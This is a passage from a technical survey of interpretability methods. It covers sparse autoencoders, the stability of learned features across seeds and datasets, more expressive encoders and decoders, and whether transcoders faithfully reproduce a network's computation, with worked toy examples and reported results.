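Some features are impossible to separate by reconstruction alone. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes this point about features that always occur together. If two features with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ always have the same strength $z$, then for any vector $v$,

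$$z\,d_1 + z\,d_2 = z\,(d_1 + v) + z\,(d_2 - v)$$

Every choice of $v$ gives a different pair of directions but exactly the same activations. The sparsity penalty merges the pair into one latent, as it did when the two bits of the small network always agreed. Later layers may still use $d_1$ and $d_2$ separately. To find out, a researcher would need to examine those layers or find inputs on which the two features have different values.

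Information can also disappear before the SAE sees it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Strength according to the SAE | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The second and third features mostly cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE assigns the strongest feature a low strength and misses another entirely. But no tool could do better from this activation alone, since the strengths in the bottom row would produce the same activation. Cui and colleagues prove that their simplified SAE, which has no offsets or sparsity penalty, fully recovers the true features when they are so sparse that two almost never occur at once.

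Less extreme guarantees exist if the dictionary is already known. A classical theorem by Donoho and Elad says that a description using $k$ features is the only one that sparse if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap (absolute cosine) between any two features. In the test with 3,200 features, $\mu$ is at least 0.36, so the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time, and the data had about 20. TopK nevertheless recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common. Recovery can therefore succeed where this theorem offers no guarantee, but researchers can't count on it.

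### Treating neighbouring activations as unrelated

An ordinary SAE also processes each activation separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) points out that this implicitly assumes neighbouring image patches are independent. Shuffling an image's patch activations before passing them to the SAE would not change the training loss. But an object usually covers several adjacent patches, and a vision model's activations reflect this. Ordinary SAEs often split one object among several latents, or learn a latent for grass that fails to activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn.

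Spatial-SAE, an alternative to ordinary SAEs, splits each patch's latent values into a smooth part, which should resemble that of neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. It recovered known concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On the vision model DINOv2, its latents matched whole regions and human concepts more closely, but it reconstructed fine detail less well.

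The artificial data had the same smooth and local parts that Spatial-SAE assumes, which partly explains its advantage there. The DINOv2 results are more informative, but a penalty for patchy latents will produce smoother ones whether or not the network uses them. An SAE can't avoid assumptions of this kind, because removing the spatial penalty restores the assumption that patches are independent.

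### Different seeds, sizes and datasets

If an SAE's dictionary depended only on the network's features, repeating the training should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

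Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. These unshared latents had lower auto-interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to understand. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

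Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activity were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement with smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with wider dictionaries and rose with longer training.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents closely matched latents in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Several other benchmark scores also barely changed with the amount of data, which is further evidence that such scores are a poor guide to which features an SAE has learned.

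The choice of training text affects which latents an SAE learns even more than the seed does. In an experiment on GPT-2 small posted on an online forum, two SAEs with 12,288 latents each, trained with different seeds, matched on about 55% of their latents. Changing the training text reduced this to between 6% and 29%, depending on the pair of datasets. The SAEs still reconstructed activations from one another's datasets reasonably well.

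Dictionary size changes the latents too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones to see how they differed. Some latents reduced the reconstruction error because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased it because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, but they could replace similar latents in it. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

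Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that SAE latents are not indivisible units, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. The parts need not be the network's units either, because the second SAE was also trained to favor sparse descriptions.

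### One structure, several descriptions

A latent that appears with only one seed can still reflect something the network represents. Suppose a network stores a quantity as a point in a plane. An SAE can describe every point with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, because any point is a positive combination of at most two of them. An SAE trained with a different seed might learn latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees instead. The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so the method that Paulo and Belrose used would find no shared latents. Yet both dictionaries span the same plane and can describe every point in it perfectly.

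Something like this seems to happen in practice. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that vary between seeds carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and that they lie within small groups of dimensions that recur across seeds. This suggests that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different directions within the same space.

In the plane example, instability counts against the claim that the direction at 0 degrees is one of the network's own units, since another run would have produced the one at 60 degrees, but it is compatible with the network storing something in that plane. It would be reasonable to treat a latent as an accident of training if it had no counterpart in other runs, even as a combination of several latents, and changing it had no predictable effect on the output.

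Stability is also limited evidence that a feature belongs to the model. If L0 is too low, training pushes every SAE to mix correlated features, so SAEs with different seeds could end up with the same wrong latents. SAEs can also have similar latents because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for the Gemma models, started from the same random seed, so similar latents in neighbouring layers may be partly due to the seed.

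### The case for sparse dictionaries

The results on seeds are also good evidence for SAEs. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so the 30% to 42% of latents that different runs share can't be coincidences. Something in the network or its data led the runs to the same directions from unrelated starting points.

Artificial data provides more direct evidence. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can occur only when "dog" does. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, far fewer than there are features, because SAEs trained on language models probably also have far fewer latents than the model has features.

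For each latent, the benchmark finds the true feature closest to its direction and measures how well the latent detects that feature. The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which reached an average F1 of about 0.88 despite being trained without labels. Linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this as a failure, since the SAEs fall short even though the data perfectly satisfies the SAE's main assumption. But it is much better than recovering 7% to 9% of features. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. This benchmark measures whether each latent tracks some real feature, whereas the earlier test measured whether each real feature, including very rare ones, has a latent. The benchmark's features also overlap less, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate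 that features in Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much if the model stored a billion of them.

Training details matter as well. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the benchmark, Matryoshka matched the true directions worst of the four types, with an average best cosine of 0.31 to 0.38, and TopK matched them best, at 0.64 to 0.83. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which didn't include ordinary TopK, Matryoshka matched them best. Reconstruction was a poor indicator of latent quality in both studies. In the benchmark's own tests, the SAEs with the best reconstruction used a more powerful encoder and had poor latents.

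SAEs can therefore find real features without labels, at least when those features are directions and the training suits the data. Nobody can check either condition directly in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has, how strongly those features are correlated, or whether real networks contain structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

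## More powerful encoders and decoders

Ordinary SAEs have two built-in restrictions. The encoder takes one linear step and then applies a threshold, and the decoder can only add directions together. Some researchers have relaxed one restriction or the other, hoping to find features that ordinary SAEs miss. A dictionary can gain capacity in three places, and each gives the tool a different way to produce structure of its own:

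| Where | What more capacity allows | What the tool might contribute by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Width | more latents | a list of its training examples |
| Encoder | more computation to decide which latents fire | properties that the network never works out |
| Decoder | more ways for latents to combine | combinations that the network never forms |

### One latent per example

Width alone can make reconstruction perfect and useless. Suppose there are $n$ different training activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, all of length 1. We give the SAE $n$ latents, use $x_j$ as both the encoder and the decoder direction of latent $j$, and let only the latent with the largest value fire. On the activation $x_i$, the values are

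$$x_i \cdot x_i = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_j \cdot x_i < 1 \ \text{ for every other } j$$

On input $x_i$, only latent $i$ fires, and it reconstructs $x_i$ exactly. Explained variance is 100% and L0 is 1, but the dictionary is just a copy of the data. The same construction works on a network with random weights. It needs only a one-step encoder, so using a weak encoder doesn't prevent it.

Testing on new text would reveal that a dictionary had merely stored its training examples, because it could only return the one most similar to each new activation. Counting the dictionary's size would also reveal this, because it takes as much space to store as the data. Bricken and colleagues tried a score of this kind, which adds up the information in the autoencoder and the data. The score didn't generally track sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed, and runs with hundreds of active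 latents could score better than much sparser ones.

Real SAEs are far from this extreme. Bricken and colleagues' widest dictionary had one latent for about every 61,000 training activations. A dictionary with fewer latents than examples, and only one active latent per activation, sorts activations into clusters. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) mentions earlier work on image networks in which k-means, a standard clustering method, beat SAEs on measures of interpretability. Clusters can therefore score well on interpretability even though they don't allow several features to be active at once, which superposition requires.

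### The argument for a weak encoder

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer encoder partly because it was practical to train on billions of activations. Their other reason, the worry about methods that are "too strong", rests on an argument with five steps:

1. To read features out of superposition, a tool must work out which few directions are active, although there are more directions than dimensions.
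2. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.
3. The network certainly doesn't solve it exactly.
4. A method that searches for the best combination separately for each activation may therefore recover features that the network can't access.
5. A one-layer encoder is built much like the network's own MLP layers, so it should recover about as much as they can.

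The second step concerns the hardest cases. A network might still recover features approximately in typical cases, so NP-hardness alone doesn't limit what it reads.

The fifth step fits the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Their SAE read the MLP activations, and the model's output scores depend almost linearly on those. A model with 30 layers can process an activation many more times. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this near-linear structure makes their results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

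The case for linear probes is incomplete in the same way, since later layers may use properties that take several steps to extract. Each transformer layer adds to the activation, so information that the next layer can't read often remains for later ones.

A defender of weak tools could reply that the researcher should look at a later layer. If the network eventually computes whether $a$ differs from $b$, the answer should appear in a simple form at the layer that computes it, where a weak tool can find it. A researcher who used a strong tool at an earlier layer would credit the network with a computation it hasn't done yet. This is a good reason to start with weak tools, but it doesn't help if the network uses a feature over several layers without ever representing it in a simple form.

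### What a single step misses

O'Neill and colleagues study the opposite risk, that a one-step encoder misses recoverable features. They call the difference between the encoder's answers and the best possible ones the amortization gap. The encoder "amortizes" the search for active features by learning a fixed rule in training instead of searching afresh for each activation.

Three features in a plane are enough to show it. Let their directions be

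$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

and let at most two be active at a time, with positive strengths. Every activation then has exactly one correct description. To report the strength of feature 1 correctly, whether or not feature 2 or 3 is also active, the encoder direction of latent 1 would have to be perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$. Only the zero vector is. If the encoder uses $d_1$ itself, it reports a strength of 1 when feature 1 is active alone, but ½ when feature 2 is equally active.

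One hidden layer solves the problem. For an activation $(x_1, x_2)$, the strength of feature 1 is always

$$\text{ReLU}\left(x_1 + \frac{|x_2|}{\sqrt{3}}\right), \qquad \text{where } |x_2| = \text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

The general proof considers $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, with $M$ smaller than $N$. Activating each feature alone and recording the encoder's $N$ values before the ReLU gives an $N \times N$ table. Its rank is at most $M$ because the activations have only $M$ dimensions. For the encoder's answers to be correct, the diagonal must hold the features' strengths and no other entry can be positive. The other entries can't be negative either, because they would reduce the reported strength of one feature whenever another was active. So the table has $N$ nonzero entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives it rank $N$ and contradicts the limit of $M$.

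The theorem is about exact recovery of every allowed combination. O'Neill and colleagues accept that a one-step encoder may do well on typical combinations, and that multi-step methods can avoid the limit.

The result also applies to the network, because a neuron in an MLP layer takes one linear step before its nonlinearity. In the example, no neuron in the next layer can recover feature 1 exactly. A stronger encoder that outputs 1 instead of ½ correctly measures what the activation contains, but the network may never compute that value. The theorem therefore shows that weak encoders miss information in the activation, but not that the network recovers it.

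### Multilayer encoders

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary, a multilayer encoder's estimates correlated with the true feature strengths nearly 10% better than the SAE's. Starting from the SAE's estimates and then searching for better ones worked best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the multilayer encoder recovered the strengths only slightly better than the SAE, while sparse coding, which runs a new search for every activation, did over 10% better.

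They then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o described 500 latents from each, and the auto-interpretability score is the F1 of predictions based on those descriptions:

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | L0 | Latents that never fire | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Multilayer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
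| Iterative search | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that these results refute the assumption that interpretable features need a simple encoder. The difference in scores is large, but the reported significance test can't have used one score per latent, because its statistic is 1,856 and the maximum for 1,500 scores is 1,499. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the iterative search's low score to poor training, but don't explain the multilayer encoder's advantage.

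A latent can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't have the feature. The multilayer encoder has 8,448 hidden units, compared with 3,072 neurons in one of GPT-2 small's own MLP layers. It could detect signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combine them into a single latent for plural names, much as a multilayer probe can. That latent would score better than two overlapping ones, even if GPT-2 never combined the signs. Latents from random networks can also score highly, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't report a multilayer encoder's score on one.

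Unlike a labelled probe, the encoder is partly constrained, because each latent has to help rebuild the activation along a fixed direction. This still leaves the encoder plenty of choice, and a more powerful encoder doesn't always produce better latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed with an artificial benchmark.

### Encoders with several steps

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a better encoder makes repeated training runs agree. Their encoder revises its answer five times:

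$$z^{(t)} = \text{Top}_k\big(S z^{(t-1)} + W(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0$$

$\text{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ values that are largest in size, whether positive or negative. The learned matrix $S$ lets latents that are already active raise or lower the others, which a one-step encoder can't do. Agreement here means the share of latents active in either of two runs that are active in both, after matching the two dictionaries:

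| Activations | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | One step | 0.318 | 0.487 |
| | Five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | One step | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| | Five steps | 0.148 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | One step | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| | Five steps | 0.191 | 0.356 |

On artificial data, the stronger encoder recovers nearly the same description on every run. On real networks, it reduces the error, but the runs agree less. Nelson and colleagues think training is the remaining obstacle, since the encoder is clearly expressive enough. Alternatively, real activations may have no single sparse description of the kind built into the artificial data, so a stronger encoder finds more equally good ones. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents.

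The extra steps made almost no difference to how well latents predicted known concepts in Pythia. Accuracy was 0.908 with five steps and 0.907 with one.

### Unfamiliar combinations

An encoder that learns a fixed rule may depend on which features usually occur together. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this by leaving certain combinations of features out of training. For instance, feature 1 might appear with feature 2 in training, and feature 2 with feature 3, but feature 1 with feature 3 only in the test. A classifier that detects feature 1 partly by looking for feature 2 does well in training but fails in the test.

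They distinguish features that a network represents linearly from features that a linear tool can read. Suppose a network stores $d$ features as directions, with $k$ active at once. The number of dimensions needed for recovery grows roughly as

$$k \log\frac{d}{k} \ \text{ for nonlinear methods,} \qquad \frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k} \ \text{ for linear ones}$$

With a million features and 100 active, these formulas give about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical language model has around 4,096. These estimates are rough because they assume that the unknown constants equal 1. If a model did store that many features, its own neurons couldn't read them all accurately in one step. It would have to read them with some error or decode them over several layers.

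In the artificial tests, the task was to tell whether one feature's strength exceeded 0.5. An iterative search with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on new combinations, with 50 to 10,000 features. With a learned dictionary, the search reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 10,000 features, the learned dictionary was poor, and its latents had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true features.

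Replacing an SAE's encoder with the iterative search, but keeping its dictionary, made no meaningful difference, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the dictionary. This is compatible with the emphasis on encoders by O'Neill and colleagues, because a better encoder can help when the dictionary's directions are right but can't do much otherwise. The experiments by Nelson and colleagues are consistent with this. On artificial data with a well-learned dictionary, replacing the one-step encoder with a search raised agreement between runs from 0.487 to 0.913, but on Pythia it lowered agreement from 0.526 to 0.472.

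On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on the iterative method's latents averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for a top-k SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe on the raw activations. None of these datasets tests combinations of concepts that are missing from the training data, so the result shows that the method is practical on a language model, but not that it handles new combinations there.

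None of the artificial experiments includes a network that reads the activations afterwards. They can show whether a tool recovers the features that produced the data, but they can't address Bricken and colleagues' worry about features that are present but that the network can't use.

### Nonlinear decoders

An ordinary decoder assumes that each latent always writes the same direction. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues relax this in *PolySAE* (2026), which keeps the one-step encoder but lets active latents interact:

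$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $a_i$ is its usual direction. The direction $b_{ij}$ appears when latents $i$ and $j$ fire together, and $c_{ijk}$ appears when $i$, $j$ and $k$ all fire together. If $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

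With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own learned direction. PolySAE gives each latent a short list of numbers $u_i$, 64 of them for GPT-2 small. It multiplies two lists entry by entry and converts the result into a direction with a shared matrix $C$:

$$b_{ij} = C(u_i \odot u_j)$$

The main example is "Starbucks" in a passage about beer with espresso. One PolySAE latent for "star" and another for "coffee" and "tea" both fire on it, and their interaction adds something that neither latent adds alone. The corresponding latent in an ordinary SAE responds to names such as Apple and Google.

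Suppose the activation is (1, 0, 0) for "star", (0, 1, 0) for "coffee" and (1, 1, 1) for "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can reconstruct all three with a latent for each of the first two and a third latent that writes (0, 0, 1). A polynomial decoder needs only the first two latents, because their product can write (0, 0, 1). Both reconstructions are exact, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-2 combined "star" with "coffee" or retrieved a stored direction for Starbucks.

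Koromilas and colleagues argue that additive decoders can't distinguish composition from co-occurrence. A decoder with product terms has much the same difficulty, because $z_i z_j$ is positive whenever both latents fire. If latents for "star" and "coffee" both fired on a word in a sentence about a film star drinking coffee, the decoder would add some of the "Starbucks" direction. One way to test the interaction would be to check whether the real activation contains that direction.

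Across four language models and three kinds of sparsity rule, PolySAE improved average F1 for predicting a concept from the single best latent by about 8 points, with gains of around 12 points on GPT-2 small and 3 on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction didn't improve overall. The error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. Since PolySAE could have matched an additive decoder by setting the interactions to zero, the reconstruction results give little reason to think that the activations contain products. The F1 gain comes from changes in when the latents fire. The ablation study compares only polynomial decoders, so it can't separate the effect of the products from that of other changes to the decoder.

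Koromilas and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the strength of each interaction and how often the two latents fire together. For an ordinary SAE, the correlation between the latents' covariance and their co-occurrence was 0.82. They take this as evidence that PolySAE captures composition rather than frequency. But the high correlation for the ordinary SAE is unsurprising, because covariance itself measures how latents vary together. Interaction strength comes from the decoder's weights, and randomly chosen lists $u_i$ would probably also give a correlation near zero.

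GPT-4o-mini scored 12% of 70,000 interacting pairs above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. It judged only passages on which both latents fired, so some would fit the combination whether or not the interaction mattered. A comparison with weakly interacting pairs would show how many.

The last test steered GPT-2 toward 27 combined concepts by adding the directions of both latents to its activations. In 21 cases, PolySAE's directions made the target word more likely than an ordinary SAE's did. With "Canada" and "oil", for example, the model named the Keystone pipeline. This is evidence that PolySAE's individual directions are useful. But the researchers added only $a_i + a_j$, not the interaction direction $b_{ij}$, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network uses the interaction.

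*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* puts the products in the latents instead. Each latent is a quadratic function of the activation, and the decoder rebuilds the products of all pairs of coordinates. The simplest latents have the form $(w \cdot x)^2$. In the two-bit network, choosing $w = (1, -1)$ gives

$$(a - b)^2$$

which detects whether the bits differ. Together with $a^2$ and $b^2$, this latent is enough to rebuild every product, since $2ab = a^2 + b^2 - (a-b)^2$. The tool could therefore list "$a$ differs from $b$" as a feature of a network that never compares them.

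On Qwen 3.5, less restricted quadratic latents gave lower reconstruction error. When only the sparsity penalty changed, agreement was 15% to 50% for individual latents, but above 90% for the overall subspace when the penalties were similar. The paper leaves to future work tests that remove latents and measure the effect on the model. It also warns that unlimited expressivity leads to trivial solutions.

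### A selectivity test for dictionaries

None of these studies ran an equivalent of the control task, so the tests below are proposals. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs to address a related problem. This statistical method compares variables with artificial counterparts to limit the share of false discoveries. A test of expressivity would also have to vary the power of the tool.

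A researcher could train a weak and a strong tool on both a trained network and a copy with random weights. Let $M$ be a score such as the auto-interpretability score, with width and L0 held equal. Selectivity could then be

$$\big[M_{\text{strong}} - M_{\text{weak}}\big]_{\text{trained}} - \big[M_{\text{strong}} - M_{\text{weak}}\big]_{\text{random}}$$

Suppose a multilayer encoder raised the score from 0.60 to 0.83 on trained GPT-2, and from 0.50 to 0.70 on the random copy. Selectivity, the difference between the two gains, would be only 0.03, so most of the gain would be possible without anything GPT-2 learned. If the score on the random copy stayed at 0.50, selectivity would be 0.23. The researcher should report all four scores, because a tool that already scores near the maximum has little room to improve.

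A closer control for a nonlinear decoder is to train it on data without interactions. An ordinary SAE's reconstructions would work, because they are sums of directions by construction and preserve which latents fire together. A researcher could train PolySAE on these reconstructions. If it learned interactions as strong as those it learns from the original activations, with equally convincing examples, its bias toward products would be enough to explain the original results.

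To find out whether the network uses what a stronger encoder recovers, researchers could intervene where the two encoders disagree. In the example with three directions, the one-step encoder gives feature 1 a strength of 1 when it is alone and ½ when feature 2 is present, while the multilayer encoder gives 1 in both cases. They would subtract $d_1$ in each case and measure the change in some output that depends on feature 1. If the change were half as large when feature 2 was present, the network would appear to rely on the one-step encoder's values. If the change were the same size, the later layers would probably be making the correction themselves, and the one-step encoder would be understating what the network can read.

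## Whether a transcoder computes as the network does

Researchers replace an MLP layer with a transcoder and trace the network's computation through it, so a transcoder must meet a stricter standard than an SAE. An SAE that reconstructs an activation from latents people can understand gives a valid description of that activation, though perhaps an awkward one for following the computation. A transcoder can accurately predict a layer's output but compute it by a different method, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list.

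A transcoder is mechanistically faithful if it computes its output in the same way as the part of the network it replaces (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). An unfaithful one may match the network on familiar inputs but give wrong outputs on others. Olah thinks the risk is limited when each transcoder covers a single layer, because it has to match the network's state after every step. Similarly, two sorting programs that must hold the same data in memory after each step are probably the same program. A transcoder can still compute differently from the network within one layer, and one that spans several layers has more room to do so.

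### Replacement models

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) spans the whole network. It computes latents $a^\ell$ from the input $x^\ell$ to each layer $\ell$, and predicts that layer's MLP output from all the latents up to that point:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_e^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

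In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku to get shorter explanations. Networks often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders represent it again each time. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced the chain with latents in layer 1.

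Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that replacing per-layer transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also changes the causal structure. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The CLT version doesn't show this interaction, so if it occurs in the network, the CLT is unfaithful.

A replacement model is the original network with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) substituted for all its MLP layers. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token. Its replacement model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test tokens. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors accumulate in the replacement model because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before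 it.

To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers fix the attention patterns and normalization at their values from the original run, then add an error term to each layer to correct the cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction errors. The resulting model matches the original network's activations exactly on that prompt.

This exact match isn't evidence that the CLT is right. If none of its latents ever fired, the error terms would supply every MLP output and the match would still be exact. A more informative measure is how much of the influence on the output comes from the prompt through latents and how much from error terms. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the share not due to errors was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

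With attention and normalization fixed, each latent's input is a weighted sum of the activity of earlier latents, plus contributions from the tokens and the error terms. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, then remove the nodes and edges that matter least. The graph doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention went to that token because it followed "Aunt".

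### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah constructed an unfaithful transcoder for a layer whose mechanism he knew. The layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which needs two ReLU units per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these units.

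Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear over and over. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the latent's activity on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it writes exactly $p$. The faithful solution uses three latents on this input and the memorizing latent does the job alone, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

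The three ordinary latents now must not fire on $p$, or the output would be twice as large as it should be. In Olah's transcoder, their encoder directions had rotated so that they didn't fire there. In an exaggerated version, the latent for $x_1$ might compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, with the other two defined similarly. The $x_1$ latent still gives 1 on $(1, 0, 0)$ and now gives 0 on $(1, 1, 1)$. But on $(1, 1, 0)$ no latent fires, so the transcoder outputs $(0, 0, 0)$ where the network outputs $(1, 1, 0)$.

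A transcoder memorizes something that the network didn't only if its training data repeats an input and its training rewards sparsity. When Olah varied the repetition and the sparsity reward, the amount of memorization depended on the product of the two. The memorizing latent is a mistake here because the absolute-value function treats $p$ like any other input. In a transcoder trained on a language model, such a latent could be correct, since language models do memorize some texts.

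The mistake is invisible in the output on $p$, but it shows up when the input changes slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, with the effect of input $j$ on output $i$ in row $i$ and column $j$. For the first three coordinates at $p$, with only the memorizing latent active in the transcoder, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

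If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). In the network, each output depends only on its own input.

Comparing weights can be misleading because different sets of weights can produce the same layer. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the layer's output, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. The Jacobian stays the same under both changes.

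Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Calculating both matrices for every example would take a lot of compute, so training instead compares their effects on a random vector $v$, using $\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2$. On average, this quantity is proportional to the full difference between the matrices.

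In the toy example, this removed the memorizing latent, though the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated. The transcoder can also exploit the training objective by using latents with large weights and very negative offsets. Because these latents are barely active, a penalty on total activity hardly affects them, but their large weights still affect the Jacobian. A penalty closer to a simple count of active latents discourages this.

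Superposition poses a deeper difficulty because if the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating that feature produces one strong response in the Jacobian and nine weak ones that are side effects. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce the side effects too. Olah therefore wants transcoders to match the Jacobian more closely, but not perfectly. He describes the whole note as very preliminary.

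### Skipping a step

A CLT can also be unfaithful by leaving out an intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small network that computes a Boolean function. An earlier account of the work on an online forum gives the details. The network computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

from inputs of +1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

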